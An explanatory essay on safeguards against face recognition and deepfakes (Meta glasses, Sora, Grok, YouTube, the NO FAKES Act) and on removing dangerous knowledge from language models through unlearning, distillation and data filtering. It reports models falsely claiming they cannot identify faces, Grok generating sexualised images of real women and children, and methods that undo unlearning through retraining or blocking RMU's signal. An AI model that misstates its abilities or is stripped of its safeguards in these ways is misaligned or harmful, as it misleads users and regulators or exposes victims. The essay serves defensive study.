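Meta has considered a version of the enrolled-people policy for its smart glasses. Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes a planned feature called Name Tag that would identify people in front of the wearer and provide information about them. Meta was considering two groups the feature could identify: people connected to the wearer on one of its platforms, and people with a public account on a site such as Instagram, even if the wearer did not know them. People familiar with the plan said it would not let wearers look up just anyone.

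The same recogniser could identify a wearer's connections or people with public accounts, but the risks would be very different. Most wearers would have a short gallery of connections, people they have some relationship with. A gallery of public accounts could be enormous, which would produce more false matches and let wearers name many strangers. People with public accounts also haven't necessarily agreed to be recognised in the street.

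Some representatives of blind people welcomed the idea. The chief executive of Be My Eyes had been discussing face-recognising glasses with Meta for a year, and the president of the National Federation of the Blind said he would support offering them at its conference. But the privacy group EPIC (2026) urged American regulators to keep the feature off the market, and 75 organisations signed a letter in April asking Meta to abandon it.

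EFF then confirmed that recognition code was already in the glasses' phone app, although customers could not yet use it. Once active, the code would turn every new face in view into a template and compare it with the templates in the user's database. According to Gadget Review, the app could also keep cropped pictures and templates of unknown faces on the phone. A policy of recognizing only enrolled people does not require storing this data, because the app could delete a stranger's template as soon as it failed to match.

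Meta removed the code within days, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) reported in *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry*. A spokesperson called the feature "purely exploratory", and Meta has not announced it as a product since, according to virtual.reality.news. Removing the code protected people more than leaving it switched off, because a researcher had already made the inactive version recognise a face. But Meta could restore the code in an update, and other companies' facial recognition tools remain available. In 2024, two Harvard students used Meta's glasses with PimEyes to identify strangers on the Boston subway.

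### When a model says it "cannot" recognise a face

OpenAI trained GPT-4V to answer some questions about people in photographs with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." This can be understood as stating a rule, as when a doctor says "I can't discuss other patients." "I can't identify people in images" is more likely to mislead because it sounds like a statement about the model's abilities. Mistral's Small 3.2 gave this answer in 2025 about a man who was not famous, although it had named Obama from a photograph. *Contextual Identity Laundering*, one user's account, describes Claude Opus insisting that it could not identify people from photographs while naming a well-known executive in its written reasoning.

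A false statement about ability can mislead people whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive. A blind user might keep retaking a photograph, thinking the lighting was bad. Someone worried about privacy might upload a picture of a friend, believing the system can't recognise faces, and a regulator might conclude there was no capability to regulate.

However, there is a reasonable case for giving the same answer about every face. If a model answered "I won't tell you" for faces it recognised and "I don't know" for the rest, users could tell which people it recognised. "I can't identify this person" is also true for most private people.

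A model that names nobody can refuse without revealing whether it recognises the person, by replying "I don't identify people from their faces." This reply is true either way, and it tells a blind user that another photograph won't help. It would be false from a model that names public figures. That model can truthfully reply "I don't know who this is" when it doesn't recognise someone. If it does recognise a private person, the same reply would be false, and "I won't say" would reveal that it recognised them. It could give one answer for everyone it doesn't name, such as "I only name public figures", but that would still tell the user that the model does not count this person as one.

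## Blocking fake images of real people

A developer may want to stop an image generator from drawing a particular person, but a selective safeguard may need to recognise that person. These are separate abilities, since a generator can draw a face without being able to identify whose it is, and a face recogniser can't draw. A developer who adds recognition to make a generator safer therefore adds a second risky capability to control the first.

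An image generator may have learned a person's likeness in training, so that a name in the prompt is enough to produce a fake, or the user may supply the likeness in a photograph. The generator in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), for example, could take pictures as inputs and transform them. Generators, like chatbots, rarely learn private people's faces, so the main danger to private people is uploaded photographs. A classmate or former partner already has a photograph, and the generator needs only the general ability to copy a face into a new scene. Deleting real people from the training data would do little to prevent these fakes.

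### Names in prompts

The simplest safeguard checks each request against a list of names. It requires no face recognition, and it stops users who type a listed name. It misses users who misspell a name or describe an actor by a famous role, unless the checker has enough information about films to identify the actor. It also blocks someone making a birthday card for a friend who shares a senator's name. Private people aren't on the list, but this puts them at little extra risk, because the generator can't reproduce someone's face from their name if they weren't in its training data.

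Deciding who belongs on the list is harder. When OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, it did not block images of adult public figures. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, Willison called this much more permissive than the policy for DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier generator. The company instead created an opt-out list. OpenAI's Joanne Jang explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post on the blog Reservoir Samples, that the company did not want to decide who was "important enough" to protect.

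With an opt-out, the company doesn't have to rank people by fame, but a politician who dislikes satire can use it as easily as a victim of fraud can. People also have to know that the generator exists, and then repeat the request to every other company that runs one. A list of names can block only requests that name the person. If someone uploads a photograph instead, the company needs some way to recognise the face.

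OpenAI was stricter with video. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), its video generator launched that September with a block on public figures in text prompts and on all other real people, except users who had agreed to appear. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* reports instead that celebrities at first had to opt out, and that OpenAI switched to opt-in after a flood of inappropriate videos. Perhaps the system card described what OpenAI meant to block, and some videos got past the filters. Cranston, a well-known actor, had the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA when he pressed for a change, but most people who find themselves in a fake video don't have that leverage.

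### Uploaded photographs

A developer can refuse photographs of people without identifying anyone in them. At launch, Sora 2 restricted all video uploads and uploads of images showing photorealistic people. Enforcing such a rule on images requires only a detector for realistic human figures, and the rule protects private people as well as celebrities. But it also stops a family from animating a photograph of a grandmother who would love to see the result.

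OpenAI later relaxed the rule. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could upload pictures of friends and relatives after attesting that everyone shown had consented. Anyone can make that promise falsely. OpenAI then has grounds to close the user's account, but a woman whose photo was copied from a social network may never learn that someone claimed she had consented. Whether or not the user had lied, OpenAI also limited what these videos could show, more tightly than for people who had enrolled their own likeness, and more tightly still for children. OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026.

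### Grok's sexualised images

In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, drew a global backlash because users were having it make sexualised images of real women and children. Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block it, and California opened an investigation, as described in PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. At first, reporters who asked about the problem received only the reply "legacy media lies."

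Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) describes three changes that X announced on 14 January. The Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. X would also stop users from creating images of people in bikinis or underwear wherever such images were illegal. Only paid subscribers would be able to create or edit images through the Grok account. TechSpot (2026) noted reports that the editing ban was easy to bypass.

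To enforce the editing ban, a program must detect a person in the photograph and determine whether the requested edit would undress them. It doesn't need to identify the person, so the ban can protect a schoolgirl as well as a singer. The program can't always distinguish a real person from a realistic invented one, but it can treat every realistic picture as real. This causes some false refusals, for example when a swimwear shop wants to edit photographs of its own models. The other two changes do less for victims, because blocking by location depends on where the user is or appears to be, and the subscription rule leaves people exposed to anyone willing to pay.

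The technology for such a ban already existed. OpenAI had tested Sora 2's filters months earlier on thousands of prompts written to produce forbidden videos. The filters blocked 98.4 per cent of the sexual videos that used someone's likeness and let through 97.6 per cent of harmless videos. For sexual content without a likeness, the figures were 96.0 and 96.2 per cent. The rule for real people may be easier to apply because it is stricter and so leaves fewer borderline cases.

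### Checking the finished picture

Other fakes contain nothing that a content rule could forbid. A picture of a man accepting an envelope of cash is harmless if the man is invented, but it could damage a candidate he resembles. OpenAI acknowledged with Sora 2 that classifiers cannot easily detect some deceptive videos because so much depends on context.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator released in April, warns that the model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes. A classifier screens each request, and a second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, examines any uploaded pictures and the finished image. OpenAI tested these checks with prompts designed to produce many kinds of forbidden images, including violent and sexual ones, so the results don't measure deepfakes separately. It ran the test in the standard mode and in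 a thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before generating an image.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden images among those generated | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Expected to be missed by both if their misses were unrelated | 2.9% | 12.0% |

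The last row is the product of the two miss rates. The actual combined miss rate was only slightly higher, so the checks mostly failed on different images, which defence-in-depth depends on. Thinking mode produced forbidden images much less often, which OpenAI attributes to training it to answer harmful requests with safe pictures. The remaining forbidden images were harder to catch, probably because they came from less obvious requests.

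As OpenAI describes them, these checks do not compare faces with a list of protected people. A developer could add a face recogniser that does. It could catch a politician's likeness however the user worded the request, and whether the image model learned the face in training or copied it from a photograph.

The recogniser would miss everyone outside the gallery, and a larger gallery would again produce more false matches. Suppose it wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people. With 10,000 public figures in the gallery, about 1 per cent of invented faces would match somebody. With 10 million people, an invented face would match about ten of them, so the generator would refuse nearly every realistic picture of a person. The company would also be able to identify 10 million people from their photographs. Face matching can therefore protect only a short list of people.

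### Consent lists for faces and voices

Sora also let people enrol their own face and voice for others to use in videos, through a feature first called "cameo" and later "characters". People who enrolled chose who could use their likeness, could see every video made with it, including other users' drafts, and could withdraw permission at any time.

A consent list bars the use of people's likenesses by default, even if they have never heard of the service, whereas an opt-out list leaves those people unprotected. But the default only helps if the company can enforce it. Sora's filters still had to catch public figures whose faces the model had learned, and private people lost some of the default's protection once OpenAI accepted photographs on the uploader's word.

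The design works better for voice assistants. GPT-4o could generate a voice from a short recording, and in rare cases during testing it imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes two safeguards. The company trained the model to speak in a few preset voices created with voice actors. It also built a separate classifier that checked the speech as the model produced it and stopped the output if the speaker didn't match the chosen preset.

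In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Of its alarms, 4 per cent were false in English (a precision of 0.96) and 5 per cent in other languages (0.95). The share of false alarms is probably higher in ordinary conversations, where imitations are rarer.

The classifier only has to recognize the approved voices. It can stop GPT-4o from imitating a president or the user's mother without a recording of either, so it protects people who aren't on any list, and it can't be used to name them. OpenAI separately trained GPT-4o not to identify speakers from their voices. The model refused 98 per cent of the identification requests it should have refused, up from 83 per cent in an early version.

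An approved voice can still resemble someone else's, and a classifier that only compares output with the approved voices can't detect the resemblance. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a preset voice called Sky after the actor Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like hers. OpenAI said the voice belonged to a different actor.

This design is hard to apply to image generators because people expect them to draw any number of new faces, whereas an assistant needs only a few voices.

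### YouTube's search for enrolled faces

Safeguards inside one company's generator don't stop fakes made with another generator, or with an open-weight model that has no filters. A platform can instead look for fakes when people upload them. YouTube does this with its likeness detection tool, which it first offered to entertainers and sports figures and then to a growing group of creators. Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026) reported that YouTube began opening the tool to anyone aged 18 or over in May 2026.

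To enrol, a person submits a government identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube makes a template from that video and from the person's appearances on their own channel. It then scans each newly uploaded video once and compares the faces in it with those of enrolled people. When it finds a match, the enrolled person can review the video and ask for its removal.

YouTube's deepfake detection tool finds faces, but people must judge whether a video is fake. YouTube warns that the results may include genuine footage, such as clips of a creator's own videos uploaded by other channels. YouTube doesn't remove matches automatically, and Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reported that a request doesn't guarantee removal, because YouTube allows parody and satire.

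The tool leaves many people unprotected. The scan covers new uploads, so it could miss a fake that was already on the site when its victim enrolled. In spring 2026 the tool matched only faces, although YouTube planned to add voices. Children can't enrol, but YouTube scans their faces along with everyone else's when they appear in a video. The tool also doesn't protect adults who don't know about it or don't want to give Google a face template.

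Privacy advocates object that the tool could make it normal to hand biometric data to large technology companies. Experts quoted in a CNBC report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, noted that Google's general privacy policy allowed the company to train AI models on public content, including biometric information. They thought this could allow misuse of creators' faces. A YouTube spokesperson replied that the tool was optional and needed a visual reference to work, and that the company used the data only to verify identity and run the feature. YouTube says it won't train Google's generative models on the data without consent. Enrolled people can separately choose whether YouTube may use their templates to improve likeness detection.

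These replies address the accusation about current use better than the concern about future use. A company can change its policy, and a thief would not be bound by it. People can't replace their face after a leak the way they can change a password. YouTube keeps the template for up to three years after the person last signs in, unless they withdraw consent or delete their account first.

YouTube also denies that it performs facial recognition on everyone in its videos. It says the tool can identify only enrolled people, and that it immediately discards the data from faces that don't match. This limits whom the tool can name, but it still has to analyse strangers' faces, as Meta's glasses do.

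### Keeping data in order to leave someone alone

Direct marketers faced a simpler version of this problem long before deepfakes. If a woman tells a company to stop sending her catalogues and it deletes everything it knows about her, the next mailing list it buys may include her name, and the company will have no record that she objected. Companies therefore keep a suppression list, which holds just enough information to recognise the people they must not contact. Britain's data protection regulator recommends this over deleting their details.

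A suppression list for email addresses can reveal very little. A company can store a hash of each address, which is a scrambled code that is always the same for the same address, and compare it with the hashes of the addresses it buys. This wouldn't work for photographs, because two pictures of the same face are different files with different hashes. To recognise a person in a new picture, the company has to store a template of their face, which could also help someone find them.

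The difficulty is greater with face search engines. PimEyes and Clearview AI have both asked people who want to be left out of their results to submit a photograph. To opt out this way, someone hiding from a stalker must give a picture of her face to a company that finds people by their faces. If the company deletes the picture, it may add her again when it collects new photographs from the web. If it keeps a template of her face, she has to trust that it will use the template only to exclude her.

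### What the law requires

American law so far requires platforms to try to recognise copies of reported images. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic computer-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Private people have the same right to removal as celebrities, but victims can use it only after someone has published the image and they have found out.

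The proposed NO FAKES Act would go beyond intimate images by giving everyone the right to authorise realistic digital replicas of their voice or likeness, with exceptions for news, satire and some other uses. Its sponsors argue that the bill would protect people from impersonation while preserving free speech, partly by letting users contest removals, according to the Office of Rep. Salazar's *Salazar, Dean, Blackburn, Coons, Bipartisan Colleagues Reintroduce NO FAKES Act*. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that the committee advanced the bill on 18 June 2026. But Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

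The amended text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would not expressly require face recognition if passed. It would require platforms that host users' uploads to remove a replica after a valid notice and to block later copies with the same digital fingerprint. That fingerprint must be unique to one piece of material, so it would not catch a new fake of the same person. The bill would impose no general duty to monitor. Developers would not be liable merely because their general-purpose generators can produce replicas, but they would be liable for tools designed or marketed mainly to copy specific people without permission.

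The bill also bars people from suing over an invented face that happens to look like them if they lack public recognition or their likeness has no commercial value. Developers therefore don't have to check every invented face against the whole population. This protection doesn't cover a chance resemblance to a celebrity with a valuable likeness, so a cautious studio might still want to compare its characters with famous faces.

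EFF opposes the bill. Its *Tell Congress* (2026) argues that platforms would essentially have to install filters for anything that might be a replica. The bill doesn't require that much filtering, but its penalties could push platforms towards it. A joint letter from EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups also warned that a platform that guesses wrong about satire could owe up to $750,000 per work. That maximum applies to platforms that have made no good-faith effort to comply. Others would owe $25,000 per work, or the actual damages and profits if those are greater. The bill reduces the penalty for a platform that reasonably believed something was not a replica, but not for one that recognised a replica and reasonably took it for satire, so EFF's concern that platforms would remove too much is sound.

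The letter also raises a problem with consent. A background actor might sign a broad release on set, or an ordinary user might click through terms of service, and so give a company control of their likeness for years. The bill caps licences from living adults at ten years and requires a reasonably specific description of the uses. But a consent list would still treat that actor as having agreed, even if they would have lost the job by refusing.

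To catch new fakes, a platform has to recognize faces as well as match files, which makes it subject to laws on biometric data. Illinois requires private companies to get a person's written release before collecting a scan of their face geometry, and it lets people sue for violations. Texas also requires consent but leaves enforcement to its attorney general. The EU's AI Act bans the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, so a company couldn't collect the whole population's faces this way, even to protect people from fakes.

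Enrolment solves this problem for the people who enrol, but not for everyone else in the videos. YouTube relies on consent to process the data of enrolled people. For the rest it relies on "legitimate interests", a ground in European privacy law that doesn't require their consent. That ground is not enough on its own when a company processes biometric data to identify someone uniquely, so YouTube's position depends largely on whether briefly scanning a stranger counts as such processing. In its guidance on video cameras, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considered a hotel that uses face recognition to spot VIP guests who have agreed to it. The board concluded that the hotel would also need the consent of every other guest it scanned. By that reasoning, a platform searching for fakes of one enrolled person would need consent from everyone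 else whose face it checked.

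## Removing a capability: unlearning, data filtering and removable modules

A platform can't search videos for fakes of one person without a program that recognises faces. But a developer can offer a model that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology. Even a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals can't extract facts that the weights don't contain.

Developers can try to remove a capability by unlearning, which alters a trained model, or by filtering the training data. A newer approach confines the knowledge to a module, a part of the network that developers can delete after training. The effectiveness of each method depends on how much of the knowledge it actually removes and how much additional training it would take to restore that knowledge.

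### An exam for dangerous knowledge

Most experiments on removal use the same test, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published version has 3,668 questions, each with four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent.

Publishing questions about real weapons secrets would be dangerous, so the experts who wrote the exam asked about knowledge that leads towards those secrets or is closely related to them. They mostly avoided defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, because developers who used the exam to decide what to remove might remove that too. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. One model scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions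 seem to be a reasonable proxy for the withheld ones.

A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model can know many facts without being able to combine them into a working plan. A model can also answer some questions using test-taking tricks. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the biology questions.

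### How RMU makes a model forget

Li and colleagues also developed an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU adjusts a model according to its activations at one layer partway through the network, rather than the words it produces, as ordinary fine-tuning does. It changes those activations so that later layers can't use them when the subject is dangerous.

The method starts with two copies of the model, one that will change and one that stays frozen. It also picks a random direction u, a list of numbers with length 1, and keeps it fixed throughout. Training then minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. The loss has two parts:

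L_forget = average over the forget set of ‖a_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over the retain set of ‖a_new(t) − a_old(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Here t is a token (a word or piece of a word), and a_new(t) and a_old(t) are the activations it produces in the changing copy and the frozen copy. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance. On dangerous text, the first part pushes the activations towards the same meaningless point c·u, where c sets how far out that point lies. On harmless text, the second part keeps the activations close to where they were. α sets how much weight the developer gives to preserving the rest of the model.

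Li and colleagues used biology papers and code related to the exam topics as the forget set and Wikipedia articles as the retain set. They tested the method on three openly available models and used MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, to check for damage to general knowledge.

| Model | Dangerous biology, before and after | Dangerous cyber, before and after | General knowledge, before and after |
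|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

All three models' scores fell most of the way to the level of guessing, and the models lost only one or two points on general knowledge. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr. After the best of them, Zephyr still scored 43.8 per cent on dangerous biology and had lost about seven points on general knowledge.

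The overall average hides large losses in neighbouring subjects. Zephyr's college biology score held up, but its scores on MMLU's introductory virology and computer security questions dropped sharply. The retain set probably explains much of this, because Wikipedia articles on all subjects give the method little information about which parts of virology to keep. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but RMU worked better without them, because training on such similar text tended to reteach the model the forgotten material. RMU therefore couldn't separate the dangerous part of virology from what a first-year student needs, which puts it closer to domain recognition than to within-domain discrimination.

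They didn't try to remove the chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general capabilities.

### Hidden knowledge and erased knowledge

The original tests suggested that the knowledge was gone. Linear probes on the unlearned models' activations did little better than guessing. An automated jailbreak search got the original Yi model to answer two test questions in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. However, Li and colleagues designed RMU for providers to apply to hosted models just before deployment, and an attacker who has the weights can do much more than write prompts.

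Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and the model had learned that date. If unlearning truly erased the date, the weights afterwards should look the same in both cases, apart from random variation. In symbols,

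I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition makes sense only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Deeb and Roger tested indirectly whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model's weights. They had a model unlearn a set of facts unrelated to one another, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the others. Retraining a model on the date of one event can't teach it the date of an unrelated event, so if its answers about the second event improve, that knowledge must have survived in the weights.

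They mainly used Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta, and tried RMU and two other methods. For knowledge from pretraining, including the WMDP questions, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88 per cent of what the original model scored after the same retraining. That figure slightly overstates the recovery, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. For example, if the original model scored 60 per cent on four-option questions, the unlearned model would score about 53 per cent. Guessing alone would score 25 per cent, so the unlearned model would have recovered 28 of the 35 points above guessing, or 80 per cent, which is still most of the knowledge.

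A control experiment supports this reading. Deeb and Roger made up a list of people with random birthdays, then gave a model that had never seen the list the same kind of retraining on part of it. The model scored at most 31.2 per cent on the rest, so the retraining itself taught it very little about them. Even when Deeb and Roger increased RMU's strength until the model's general performance collapsed, retraining still recovered much of the supposedly forgotten material.

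Facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove. When Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35 per cent. Researchers who test unlearning on recently taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it would work on what a model learned in pretraining, including dangerous biology.

High recovery on this test shows that the knowledge survived, but low recovery doesn't prove that it is gone, because another attack might recover it. The test also needs facts that are unrelated to each other, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, whose parts are all connected.

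*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, explains how so much can survive. When a dangerous subject comes up, the RMU version of Zephyr adds a large meaningless signal to its activations, which drowns out everything else. When the researchers identified and blocked that signal, the model became coherent again and regained about 71 per cent of the biology score it had lost and about 45 per cent of the cyber score. The rest of the loss seems to have a deeper cause, since blocking the signal didn't reverse it.

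Removal by this mechanism may still depend on capability, because the altered model adds the signal only when a dangerous subject comes up, so some part of it must still recognise such subjects. In that respect RMU resembles a refusal, except that the model produces gibberish instead of declining to answer. One of the WMDP researchers, replying to the note, wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a kind of robust refusal.

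Even if unlearning worked perfectly, developers would still find it hard to decide what to erase. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) notes that some advocates of unlearning assume a developer can single out a dual-use topic such as synthetic biology. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) treats dual-use knowledge as a main reason unlearning can't be a complete solution, and adds that unlearning can conflict with a model's other safety mechanisms.

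### Copying the behaviour into a new model

If old knowledge survives in a model's weights, one fix is to train a new model by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing "teacher" model. Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models. A student that starts from random weights can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal, so it might not acquire knowledge that is absent from those outputs.

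In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this on small models with 100 million weights. They trained one model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. The English-only model represented the ideal result of unlearning Korean, since it had never learned any. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text.

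The bilingual model now seemed to have forgotten Korean, but when Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean, it picked the language up much faster than the English-only model. A student model that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The pattern was the same in an arithmetic experiment, where the models had to forget multiplication and division. A developer therefore can't establish from a model's answers alone that knowledge is gone, because two models that behave alike can differ greatly in how quickly they relearn it.

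In practice, no ideal model is available to copy, so Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods, including RMU, and distilled each unlearned model into a fresh student. The students resisted relearning far better than their teachers did, though less so when the unlearning had worked badly.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them. They call this method UNDO, and its starting point is

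θ_damaged = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N,

where N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to destroy. Distillation then repairs the damage by training the model on the unlearned version's outputs. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with both numbers at 1 the student starts from scratch. More damage gave more resistance but needed a longer repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also needed labels on only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

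The results were weaker on dangerous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and tested it on WMDP. It slowed relearning, but the model's general knowledge score fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and some rival methods slowed relearning about as well for similar damage. They suspect they trained too little, since the repair used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training. A large developer could use much more, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work at full scale.

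### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering leaves no hidden knowledge to recover. Researchers outside the large companies rarely test it because each test requires training a model from scratch. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, says AI companies reveal very little about how they filter.

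*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public experiment on data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed mainly in how much biology text the filters had removed from their training data.

Filtering began with a program that searched every document for a list of technical terms and kept any document with fewer than two. This cleared more than 90 per cent of documents with almost no computation. The remaining documents could then go to a small language model that classified each text as a whole as either containing dangerous knowledge or being ordinary biology. The whole process took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the main model.

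O'Brien and colleagues compared two versions of the filter. The stricter one dropped every document that the word search flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42 per cent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. The milder one used the classifier in the final phase and dropped only 4.96 per cent there, so it kept nearly half of the documents that the word search alone would have removed.

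To stop models from scoring by guesswork, the researchers left out biology questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense, and ordinary school and college biology.

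The filtered models also resisted tampering much better than earlier safeguards, which typically fail within a few hundred steps of further training. After O'Brien and colleagues trained them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, they still had much less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered model. Filtering's protection lasted more than ten times as long as that of circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects.

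Further training on harmless text (Wikipedia articles) quickly stopped circuit breaking from working, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. A hospital that adapted an open model to its own records could therefore disable a circuit breaker by accident, but this training couldn't give a filtered model the dangerous knowledge it had never learned.

Filtering increases the time, data and skill needed to teach a model the filtered subject, but a model can still learn it from enough text. The text used in the attack was only about 0.06 per cent as long as the original training data, and the longest attack took roughly 17 hours on two specialised chips. A well-funded group could train for far longer.

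Further training can partly restore a capability removed by data filtering. The developers of Evo 2, an openly available model of DNA released in 2025, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data, and the model predicted such sequences poorly. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, then trained it further on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. This improved its predictions for other human viruses, but the recovery was partial, and predicting a sequence is much easier than designing a virus that works.

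A narrower filter achieved less. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed documents that a classifier rated as harmful on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model's WMDP score fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss in science, code or prose. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 per cent reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance and filtering removed 2.9 of them, but two-thirds of that margin remained. The two experiments used different models and different versions of WMDP, so they don't isolate the effect of the filter's breadth. However, O'Brien and colleagues probably got closer to chance partly because they also discarded so much ordinary biology.

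### What a filter has to know

Like a selective refusal, a filter works only if someone or something recognises what is dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, the knowledge needed to keep biology out of the small model came from people and from a much larger language model that already had it. The larger model, with 70 billion weights, compiled a list of terms from 24,453 biology papers, and the search program only matched those terms. Experts labelled some of the documents used to train the classifier.

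Chen and colleagues tried several filters that needed different amounts of knowledge. The cheapest searched for the names of dangerous substances and similar terms. One of the others depended openly on the restricted knowledge. For this filter they made a "canary" model that specialised in harmful weapons text, and compared how well it and an ordinary model predicted each document. The rule amounts to

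flag document x if L_ordinary(x) − L_canary(x) > τ,

where L is the average error in predicting the next token and τ is a threshold. A document that the canary finds much easier to predict than the ordinary model does probably resembles the harmful text. To build such a filter, a developer has to make a model more dangerous than the one it is meant to protect.

Chen and colleagues also needed harmful documents to test the filters on, so they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusals write harmful answers to WMDP questions. The best filter, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, reached an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents a filter finds with the share of documents it flags that are harmful. Running this filter on all the training data would have cost too much, so they used a far smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, which scored 0.94.

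A more knowledgeable model didn't always filter better. When Chen and colleagues had the larger model check what the smaller one had flagged, the trained model's WMDP score rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the invented documents used in the test, and that short instructions can't capture what counts as harmful.

The evidence supports the weak form of the dependence. A small classifier that could not plan an attack can still recognise dangerous biology well enough to be useful. The larger models and the experts contribute mainly at the start, when they draw up lists and label examples. The developer can also keep the filter private or delete it after training, so users of the finished model never have access to it. A capability-dependent refusal, by contrast, leaves the knowledge in a system that answers the public.

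Filters also mislabel some data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studies removing individual tokens rather than whole documents, reports that filtering can still work despite wrong labels if the developer uses enough compute for pretraining.

### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering produces a model with a fixed set of knowledge. A developer who wanted one version with virology for vaccine laboratories and another without it for everyone else would have to train two models. Four restricted subjects, each either present or absent, give 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, and training 16 large models would be far too expensive.

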